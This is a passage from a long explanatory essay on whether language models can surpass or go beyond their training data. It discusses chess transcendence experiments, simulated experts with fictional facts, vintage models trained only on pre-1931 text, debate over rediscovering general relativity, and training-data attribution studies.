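Anderson and colleagues wrote that all nine Maia networks played above the rating range they were trained on, including those trained on players rated 1500 and higher. If the mistakes of 1500-rated players were too similar to average out, Maia 1500 shouldn't have played better than those players. But Maia takes the board as its input, while Zhang and colleagues' models have to work out the position from a list of moves.

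The 1500 model may, then, have reached a limit of its own. A limit common to all three models would explain why they ended up at roughly the same strength. Illegal moves could contribute to that limit. At a temperature of 0.001, five tries at a move will nearly always give the same text, so a model whose first try is illegal usually loses the game. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of illegal moves on similar models that they had trained further on grandmasters' games. Between 13% and 22% of the models' games against Stockfish's weakest setting included an illegal move, and blocking such moves raised the scores of the five best models by 11 to 15 points out of 100.

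But network size doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Frisoni and colleagues gave the same grandmaster training to all three of Zhang and colleagues' models and to a fourth model with 50 million parameters, which had learned from Lichess games without a rating cap. The fourth did clearly better than the other three, while raising the cap from 1000 to 1500 had helped only a little. A more direct test would be to train larger models on the games capped at 1500. If those models played above 1500, the players' errors were varied enough for a model to outplay them.

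### Voting on positions nobody has reached

In the proof, every player has an opinion on every position, but a real game soon reaches positions that none of the players ever faced. To apply the vote to those positions, a model has to estimate what the players would have done, based on positions it represents as similar. When Zhang and colleagues mapped the last-layer activity of one of their models, positions with similar chances of winning appeared near each other, although the training text contained only moves and final results.

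This makes it hard to say that the experiment favors either explanation of where abilities come from. A vote that removes the players' occasional mistakes is compatible even with the strong cultural claim. But the model couldn't have looked up the votes, so it must have learned enough about chess to extend the players' habits to new positions, as we would expect from the predictive explanation. Shalizi would presumably call this extension smoothing.

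A model's ability to extend what it has learned also has limits. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves, and found that its knowledge of how the pieces move carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than its judgement about which move to make. They had removed every training position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. On ordinary test positions, the model's moves were always legal and matched Stockfish's first choice 56% of the time. On the kinds of position they had removed, about 97% of its moves were legal, but only about 30% matched. On extreme boards with up to 15 white knights, 90% were legal and only 2% matched.

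*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found a related weakness in models that, like Zhang and colleagues', predict the next token of Lichess games. An adversary tried to steer each game towards a position where the model would make an illegal move. This worked significantly more often when the game began with 10 to 30 random legal moves per player, probably because models that play sensible moves tend to stay in familiar positions, where they look more reliable than they are. A rating of 1500 therefore describes a model's strength in ordinary games, and the model might play considerably worse from random starting positions.

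### Denoising, selection and generalization

Voting is only one way a model can outperform its sources. Abreu and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the chess experiment, distinguish three: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Each requires something different of the data, and these requirements are hard to check in natural text because nobody knows exactly what each writer believed.

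This is why the team used simulated experts and fictional facts. They took the structure of a graph of real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had a language model replace the names with fictional ones. The resulting graph had about 25,000 people, places and other entities, connected by 54,500 facts of 39 kinds. One fact is that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Since these facts were new, no model could have learned them in pretraining. Each simulated expert had its own copy of the graph, which could contain errors, such as a wrong country. The experts wrote paragraphs stating the facts in their copies, one entity at a time. After training on these paragraphs, a model had to complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is".

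Denoising is the majority vote from the chess experiment. It requires experts to write about the same subjects and make independent errors. In the test with 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model needed a temperature of zero to be highly accurate. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as expected from the proof about averages.

#### Selection

People often share misconceptions, however, and a vote will then confirm them. A model can still do better than everyone if people write mainly about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 10% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the text is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. It beats both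 of them even at a temperature of 1, because the two no longer have equal weight on each question, as the earlier proof assumed.

For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence without a change in temperature requires

E[(r(a) − r(b)) × (g(a) − g(b))] > 0

where r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the share of the text on that question that the expert wrote, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, the expert who is better on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer knew more about everything and also wrote more about everything, the inequality would hold, but mixing in the cryptographer's text could only make the model worse than the lawyer.

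The team divided the facts into 5,000 subject areas and gave each expert accurate knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the graph. They varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. At the strictest setting, an expert never wrote about a subject on which all their beliefs were wrong, while at the loosest, experts wrote down such beliefs 20% of the time. With enough experts, the models approached perfect accuracy, and making the experts stricter always improved accuracy.

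That range is narrow compared with the web, where people often write about subjects they don't understand. The experts' false beliefs were also random substitutions, even though selection is supposed to work when experts share misconceptions, so voting may have contributed to these results as well. A stronger test would give most of the experts the same false beliefs.

*Mixture of Masters* builds selection into a chess model. Frisoni and colleagues trained separate copies of one small model on the games of individual grandmasters, such as Magnus Carlsen, and joined the best five with a component that gives most weight to two of them at each step. They argue that training on everyone's games at once flattens the players' styles and suppresses rare but good moves. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, the combined model scored 15 points higher than the original model on a 100-point scale, and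 the best single copy scored 11.5 points higher. The combined model also beat a version of itself whose copies had learned from random mixtures of the same games. It is still far weaker than the grandmasters it learned from, so this isn't transcendence, but the results suggest that a majority vote can throw away useful knowledge.

#### Questions that no single expert could answer

Generalization covers questions that require facts from two different experts, such as which award a film's screenwriter won. Abreu and colleagues tested this with a larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Each expert now knew one subject area and made no mistakes. To teach the format, the training text also included 80,000 two-step facts whose steps both came from the same expert's area. The test used only two-step facts whose steps came from different experts' areas.

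The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the two-step questions correctly. Simply naming the most common answer of the right type would have scored about 20%. Rewriting the paragraphs in more varied language raised the model's score to 37%. Letting it write down the linking entity (here, the screenwriter's name) before answering helped most, raising the score above 60%. The team points out that this turns the problem back into selection, since each step is then a fact that some expert has stated.

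The team theorises that models generalise when that is simpler than memorising. A model can memorise every two-step answer separately, or it can store the single facts and learn one method for chaining them. The more two-step examples the data contains, the simpler chaining becomes by comparison. This experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and only 54,500 single facts, so chaining should have been simpler unless the method is very hard to learn. The model's accuracy rose steadily as the team added examples, but 34% is far below what one would expect of a model that relied on chaining.

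*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) looked inside transformers as they learned to answer similar questions. Whenever models that had practised on two-step examples using the relevant facts answered a new combination correctly, the linking entity appeared in their middle layers. So transformers can learn to chain facts without writing out the steps, but having both facts in the training data doesn't guarantee that they will.

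### Beyond chess and invented facts

Zhang and colleagues also tried low temperatures on a reading test in which language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters scored better as the temperature fell. This supports the idea that lower temperatures remove noise in ordinary language too. The result doesn't demonstrate transcendence, because nobody knows how well the people who wrote the models' training data would have done on the same test.

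Work on robots suggests that variety can also be harmful. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) trained robots on demonstrations that differed in how much the movements varied. Moderate variety helped when the learner was weak, as when it had only a few demonstrations of how to stack cubes. Once a learner could do the task from consistent demonstrations, more variety mostly hurt performance. In tests on real robots, success at placing an object and at opening a drawer fell steadily as variety increased. The average of two good ways to reach around an obstacle isn't necessarily a good way, so disagreement between demonstrators is useful only if the learner can choose between their approaches.

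An alternative to treating all sources equally is the method in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which estimates how expert each demonstrator is and uses those estimates when learning from their actions. With six demonstrators who acted optimally only about 10% of the time on average, it significantly outperformed every competing method that hadn't been given the true answers. A plain majority vote would be unlikely to find the optimal actions there unless the bad ones were widely scattered.

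Majority votes become even less reliable when all the votes come from copies of one model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agree on. After 846 training steps on science problems, a model with 3 billion parameters was giving zero as its final answer to unrelated questions, including one about a sugar solution and one about the top speed of a wheel. Its working contained the correct results, but training had removed the disagreement between its final answers. Every attempt ended in zero and received the full reward, so the vote no longer helped identify correct answers.

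None of the three modes covers a skill that is new to everyone, and Abreu and colleagues say their framework leaves out "skill discovery." *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) comes closer. In one experiment, a model received five integers and had to find a combination of operators it had never seen in training, then write out the derivation. The model succeeded, which shows that the transformer architecture doesn't prevent a model from recovering a rule missing from its data. It is still unknown whether training on ordinary language has the same effect, since the rules there are looser and the examples noisier. And if the model already knew the individual operators, what it did was closer to generalization than to discovery.

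## Models trained only on old books and newspapers

A model's discovery is easier to recognise when people already know the answer but the model cannot have read it. Researchers can arrange this by training a model only on text from before a chosen date. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls such a model a vintage language model. It learns by next-token prediction and can have the same architecture as a modern model, but its training data contain nothing that people found out after that date.

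Training a model only on text from before a certain date is a good test of the cultural explanation, which in its strong form implies that the model can't have any knowledge or skill that people lacked at the time. Telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 isn't a substitute, because the instruction doesn't reliably remove what the model knows about later years (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, *Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

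People in 1930 could already tell stories, argue and do arithmetic, so a vintage model that does these things fits either explanation. Only skills that nobody had at the cutoff can distinguish between the two.

### A 1930 model and its modern twin

Nick Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained talkie, a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works published up to then. In September 2026, Yakura and colleagues still counted talkie among the largest vintage models.

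The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation, but on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages. On standard tests, talkie performed about as well as its twin at core language understanding and numeracy, but worse on questions of knowledge. Some of those questions concern things that did not exist in 1930. Removing them roughly halved the gap, though talkie still scored lower on average.

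The similar scores on language and numeracy show that models don't need web text to learn these skills. They learn them about as well from century-old text, which has no forums or software manuals and covers very different subjects. This was worth testing because nearly all other language models have learned from the web, either directly or through text that other models wrote. But the result doesn't help us choose between the explanations, because the writers of 1930 had both skills.

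Levine and colleagues also tried to measure how well talkie predicts the future. They computed its loss, in bits per byte of text, on each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. The loss rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. A model that could predict some of the century's history should show a slower rise, but it's hard to say what counts as slow because nobody has a score for a well-informed person from 1930. The loss also rises when a description contains new names and words, however predictable the event was.

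### Learning Python from examples in the prompt

Python, a programming language, dates from 1991, and no one in 1930 had programmed a digital computer. Levine and colleagues tested whether a vintage model could learn to write Python using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They compared pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained on old text and one on the web, at increasing amounts of training. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, so a vintage model had to learn the language from the prompt, through in-context learning. It had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one to be correct.

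The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on a great deal of code. The vintage models' scores rose slowly but steadily with more training. All of their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

The most interesting success involved a simple cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, going back to a after z. If we number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25, the function replaces letter n with

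(n + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. So c (2) becomes h (7), and y (24) becomes d (3), because 29 leaves a remainder of 3. The model had to write the function that decodes the message. It copied the program and changed one character, turning the plus sign into a minus:

(n − 5) mod 26

This takes h back to c, and d back to y.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model could also succeed by chance in 100 attempts. Suppose a model only copies the example with small random changes, and one attempt in 50 flips the right sign. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A better measure would compare how often the model flips that sign when asked to decode and when asked for something else.

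The idea of decoding is old; Edgar Allan Poe explained how to break a cipher in "The Gold-Bug" in 1843. Even if luck played no part, the model would have combined an idea from its training text with a notation from its prompt, which is closer to the generalization that Abreu and colleagues studied than to discovery. Still, no writer in the training data could have produced that line of Python. The strong cultural claim covers this case only if the examples in the prompt also count as culture that the model passes on.

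The steady improvement matters more than any one solution. If larger vintage models begin to write programs that differ substantially from the examples, copying will no longer explain their success. Levine and colleagues say the ability is still far from notable.

### Old prose and modern tests

The twin was meant to differ from talkie only in its data, but old and new text differ in much more than what their writers knew. Yakura and colleagues say that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff date.

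One difference is wording. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and several other models on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday situation. Guessing would score 25%. They first removed questions that needed modern knowledge, leaving subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life, but this made almost no difference to the scores. Then they had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite questions in an older style, so that "baking cookies" might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

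| Model | Training text | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | Web, up to 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model from 2025, led talkie by 15 points with modern wording but by less than two with old wording. TypewriterLM went from 12 points behind GPT-2 XL to about one point behind. The two sets of questions differ, since only 2,048 of the 5,362 were included in the rewritten version, and Claude may have made some of them easier or harder. But changes this large suggest that vintage models seem to lack some skills partly because they are unfamiliar with how people write now. Some of the remaining gap between talkie and its twin may have the same cause.

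### Scanning errors and a shortage of text

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's text came from paper, and most of it was transcribed by software that often misreads printed characters. A scanned page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* came out as a mixture of words, carets and stray punctuation. Levine and colleagues measured the effect of these errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions had only 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer recognition software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, so a model trained on its output would no longer be learning only from old text.

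These transcription errors could account for much of talkie's deficit. Levine and colleagues suspect that the deficit comes from both poor transcription and the range of subjects in the old text. It would be fairer to compare talkie with a twin trained on web pages with scanning errors added at the same rate.

Old text is also scarce. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library, and went through the collection about two and a half times during training. Even talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than a twentieth of the 5.9 trillion used for Olmo 3. On HellaSwag's original questions, talkie only just beat GPT-2 XL, a model with about an eighth as many parameters. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. But the supply of text from before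 1931 is fixed, so vintage models may never reach the scale of today's leading systems. When a vintage model fails at a task, the main cause may be too little training data rather than its cutoff date.

### Leaks from the future

Vintage models can look better than they are when later text leaks into their training data. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie correctly named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws. It had also learned some facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter through a modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue, and Levine and colleagues' filter missed some of them. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, to the scanned volumes responsible. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the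 American Civil Rights Act of 1964 because the catalogue dated some journals by their first issue, which gave later volumes dates that were too early.

To measure how common such leaks are, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 historical events and had a modern model mark the answers. Their strict standard required the right year and correct information that was not in the question. By that standard, talkie recalled 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none of the 1,025 after it. By a looser standard that ignored the year, it recalled 0.9% of the later events. The low rates for later events don't rule out leaks, because a model that fails to recall most events from its own period would also fail to recall most of what had leaked. Even a single leaked physics article could spoil a test of discovery.

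Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old books with a regular structure to teach talkie to converse. But they then rewarded answers that Claude rated highly, and finished by training it on conversations between talkie and Claude. After this process, an earlier, smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles.

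Claude could also have taught talkie facts during post-training. By the strict standard, talkie's recall of events from before its cutoff rose from 2.9% before post-training to 34.5% after it. The most likely reason is that a base model often continues a question instead of answering it. If Claude had supplied much of the history, talkie might also have recalled more events from after 1930, although the team could have filtered those out. The comparison with the twin avoids this problem because both were base models.

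Luo and colleagues were stricter. Every answer they used to teach TypewriterLM had to consist of words from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". Modern models still helped them write the questions and choose the examples, so even this method doesn't completely exclude modern influence.

### Giving a model the evidence for quantum theory

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried to get a model trained on text from before 1900 to arrive at quantum theory and relativity, in a project called Machina Mirabilis. According to his model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he began with a model of 3.29 billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens. He continued its pretraining on physics texts and taught it to hold a conversation. He then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century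 physics could not explain.

One of these problems was the photoelectric effect. Light can knock electrons out of a metal, but only if its frequency is high enough, and making low-frequency light brighter doesn't help. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate packets. Other problems concerned radioactive decay and the radiation given off by hot bodies. The model's task was to explain why the physics in its training data failed to account for these phenomena.

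This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and he lists a later version, v11, as the best. The score combines all the physics problems, so it doesn't show how the model did on quantum theory compared with relativity. It is also slightly inflated, because Hla chose the training step where it peaked.

In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the Chinese journalist 张 (2026) summarises a *Nature* article about such experiments. In one answer, the model described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it got no further. Most of its attempts failed, and it usually imitated the language of its sources without understanding how the phenomena were related. It generally did no better when Hla gave it the elevator thought experiment that later helped Einstein reach general relativity.

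Even the model's answer about pulses may come from its training data. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a rapid succession of independent pulses, and a collection of physics texts from the period could easily include his account or a summary of it. Researchers could tell whether the model discovered the idea or repeated it by testing whether the model can use it, for example to work out how the electrons' energy should depend on the light's frequency.

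The cutoff was not entirely firm either. According to Hla's page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, his standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, and he made a separate version without it. The page for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* says the added physics texts date from before 1905, so they could include Max Planck's 1900 work on energy quanta, which began quantum theory. The reinforcement learning may also have passed on later knowledge, since a person who designs a reward for good explanations of the photoelectric effect already knows the correct one.

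All these problems favour the model, and it still mostly failed. This is evidence against the idea that a small model can learn to do physics from prediction alone. It is only weak evidence about larger models, because a modern model of the same size would also struggle with the physics, even after training on the answers.

### Could a model of 1911 find general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a harder version of the experiment at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He regards this as a test of whether an AI system is truly general.

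The test's difficulty depends on what Einstein still had to do in 1911. Zahavy (2026) retells the history in *LLMs can't jump*. Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity applied only to observers moving at constant velocity. In 1907, while writing a review of it, he realised that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. From this he concluded that the effects of gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which physicists call the equivalence principle. In 1912 and 1913 he worked with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann on the geometry of curved space. They found nearly the right equations but wrongly decided that these did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein needed two more years to correct the mistake.

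By 1911 the equivalence principle was already in print, in a review by Einstein, so a model trained on text up to that year could have learned it from the text. To test whether a model can arrive at the principle independently, the training text should end in 1906. The language of the text matters too. Einstein published in German, and a standard account of the mathematics he needed had appeared in French in 1900. A model like talkie, trained almost entirely on English, would have missed much of both.

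### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, thinks that current language models would fail. His argument uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Someone who knows that rain wets the street and sees rain can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who has often seen rain and wet streets together can infer by induction that rain wets the street. Someone who finds the street unexpectedly wet can guess that it has rained, which Peirce called abduction. Unlike deduction, induction and abduction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

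Zahavy grants that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction. He then argues that neither could have produced general relativity.

Newton's theory made so few errors that a system that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had almost nothing to correct. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches its weight. The only known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. If the system detected this anomaly at all, it would probably have added a planet, as the astronomers did, before revising its account of space and time.

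Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's principles, and that it might have caught Grossmann's mistake. But deduction needs axioms to start from, and no deduction leads to the principles themselves. Einstein reached them by imagining what an observer would feel in a falling or accelerating box. Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of this step because they have only words. He recommends giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable and observing what happens inside.

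He also cites an experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. 张 reports that the model produced a different law for each system, each with its own errors, and did not find the law of gravity. This is a problem for the predictive explanation generally, because the data followed one short formula and training the model to predict the data did not lead it to that formula.

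### What the argument leaves open

Zahavy's point about errors is convincing for a system that learns from planetary motion, but a language model's loss is measured on text, and physicists before 1911 wrote a great deal about what was wrong with their theories. They could not reconcile Newton's forces, which acted instantly at a distance, with Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, in which influences spread through fields. Zahavy himself says that this conflict, not a measurement, led Einstein to look for a new theory of gravity. He thinks an AI system could find the conflict by searching the literature for inconsistencies, as it might search a program for bugs.

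Training may still not teach a model to resolve such a conflict, because passages on the foundations of physics are too rare to affect the loss much. Branwen would expect a large enough model to understand such passages eventually.

"Abduction" also covers much more than what Einstein did. Guessing that it has rained is abduction, and language models make such guesses all the time. Zahavy says that the puzzles of ARC, a test in which the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, already require an abductive leap. If so, a model that solves them has made one. The claim needs to be limited to inventing principles that nobody has stated, which makes it more plausible but much harder to test. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) describes the models' capacity for abduction as poorly understood and introduces a test of it called Elenchos.

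It is less clear that the leap requires a body. Einstein's readers understood his falling man from a sentence, but they had all felt their own weight, which a language model has not. Old books describe many falls, lifts and ships at sea, and nobody knows whether those descriptions are enough. Zahavy also believes that great scientists are guided by strong convictions about how the world must be, such as Kepler's belief in the central place of the Sun. The newsletter The Ruffian adds the example of Faraday, whose Christian faith led him to expect a unity behind nature's separate forces. People wrote these convictions down, so a model can learn from books what Kepler believed, but it may lack the persistence to follow one such belief through years of failed equations. That persistence depends as much on how developers train and use a model after pretraining as on its pretraining data.

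The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the dispute. Zahavy limits his proposal about physical simulation to the physical sciences and says that mathematics would need a different kind of simulation. Mullainathan considers one of the earlier results, the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a real conceptual advance because the AI system introduced small new abstractions. He adds that the disproof also combined ideas already in the literature, unlike Einstein's leap. The system had been trained on modern mathematics, so its success can't show what a model would do without that training.

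General relativity may be a poor discovery to start with, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed Hassabis's test. Researchers would therefore learn little about a model's ability from its failure. Levine and colleagues suggest trying a range of later inventions and ideas, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the process behind photocopiers. With enough cases of varying difficulty, researchers could compare models of different sizes and see whether rediscoveries increase with size faster than leaks of later text into the training data can explain.

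## Swapping, tracing and removing training documents

A cutoff date removes thousands of subjects at once and also changes the style of the text, so researchers can't use it to tell which documents a particular ability depends on. To find those documents, they have used more selective methods. They have trained the same models on different collections of text, estimated how much individual documents contributed to an answer, and removed everything on a chosen subject from the training data. In all these experiments, the models still learn by predicting the next token.

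### The same models on different collections

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They used two very different architectures: Llama, a transformer, which can use every earlier token directly, and Mamba, which keeps a running summary of earlier tokens. They trained each on three collections: FineWeb-Edu, web pages selected for educational value; C4, a more general set of web pages; and a version of the Pile, which mixes web pages with academic papers, code and other sources.

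For every checkpoint, the team measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. Plotting the second against the first gives a loss-to-loss curve. A model moves down its curve as it trains, and the shape of the curve shows how much a given improvement in prediction helps with the tests. The curves fit the formula

L(test) ≈ K × (L(text) − E(text))^κ + E(test)

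where the two E terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on that collection could reach, and K and κ are fitted to the data. This is called a shifted power law. The power law relates the parts of the two losses that training can still remove, and the E terms shift it away from zero. If κ were 1 and K were 2, for example, every 0.1 that a model took off its loss on text would take 0.2 off its loss on the tests.

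Llama and Mamba followed almost the same curve whenever they were trained on the same collection. If one architecture were better suited to the tests, it would have had its own curve. Changing the collection moved the curve a long way, while model size, the length of text a model could see at once and the optimiser settings made next to no difference, and the choice of tokens had little effect. The table gives losses for models of about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens of training, so lower numbers are better. MMLU is the set of exam questions in 57 subjects on which Chinchilla beat Gopher.

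| Training text | Architecture | FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 |

The models trained on the Pile and on C4 predicted FineWeb-Edu text about equally well, but the C4 models did better on HellaSwag's everyday situations and clearly worse on MMLU's exam questions. Switching the architecture from Llama to Mamba changed the HellaSwag loss by at most 0.03 and the MMLU loss by up to 0.29, which is still less than the MMLU difference between the Pile and C4.

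These results support Betker's impression that models trained on the same data end up alike. They also extend it slightly, because these checkpoints already lay on the same curve while still far from their lowest possible loss.

The curves don't show how much computation a model needs to reach a given point, so one architecture can still be better than another by needing less. They also don't show whether a model can answer the test questions correctly. Mamba never did better than guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, although its loss on the answers fell as the formula predicts. Since every model learned with a standard next-token loss, the experiment can't show how much the objective contributes.

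Which collection is best also depends on the model, since a larger model can learn from text that is useless to a smaller one. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took about 670 million tokens of raw web text and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept only 2.1% of it. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, but models with 330 million or more did best on the raw text after many passes through it. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words the team had randomly shuffled. Mohri and colleagues suggest that this is because a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together.

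### Estimating what one document contributes

Comparing whole collections doesn't show which individual documents matter. The direct way to measure a document's effect on an answer is to remove the document, retrain the model and see how the answer's probability changes. Doing this for millions of documents would take too much compute, so researchers estimate the effect from a model they have already trained, which is called training-data attribution.

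One common method, the influence function, estimates what would happen if a document counted slightly more in the training loss:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L describes how the loss on the document changes with each of the model's weights, and ∇f does the same for the log probability of the answer. H is the curvature of the whole training loss, which measures how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values.

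Suppose a model has a single weight, with a gradient ∇L of −2 and a curvature of 4. The negative gradient means that raising the weight would make the document easier to predict, so emphasising the document raises the weight, at a rate of 2/4 = 0.5. If the log probability of the answer rises by 3 for each unit of the weight, the document's influence is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the curvature were 40, the influence would be only 0.15, because the same change in the weight would do more to worsen the model's predictions of the other documents. In a real model, H has a row and a column for each of billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

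### Answers for facts, methods for sums

This method produced some of the first direct evidence on how language models learn to reason. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions, easy by today's standards, covered arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations.

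For factual questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% of the time for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the team found the answer among the top documents only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. Documents elsewhere in the sample contained some of the worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents had little influence.

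The documents that influenced the models' reasoning often showed how to do the task. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included one that gave the method in code or as a formula, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, which used different numbers. This was mostly not the case for questions that looked similar but needed no calculation.

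This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models look up worked answers and stitch them together. The cultural explanation could still be right, because people wrote the formula and the code, but the model had to be able to apply a written method to new numbers.

Ruis and colleagues could only search a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the models' training data. If the models relied on rare documents outside the sample, the search would have missed them. The researchers consider this unlikely for elementary arithmetic, especially because the documents they found were so relevant. They also left out the documents used in post-training.

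### Social and scientific reasoning in OLMo3-7B

Scores for single documents are noisy, so in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) averaged them over groups of similar documents. They used OLMo3-7B because its training data are public. They sorted web documents and scanned PDFs into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each. Their method compares how training on a document would change the model's weights with the change that would improve the model's answers to a test. The document gets a positive score if the two changes point in the same direction.

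They did this for four tests. SocialIQA has questions about people's motives and feelings in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge has science questions that require reasoning. The other two were the social science and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) questions in MMLU, which mainly require knowledge.

Scores for the other three benchmarks followed similar patterns, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.86, but their correlations with SocialIQA were only 0.06 to 0.22. Manuals and other documentation scored highly for those three, while texts about literature and social life supported only SocialIQA. Customer-support pages about literature were the most extreme group, scoring 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA and below average for the rest. According to the project's page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), these pages are about 245 words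 long and full of dialogue and words like "I" and "you".

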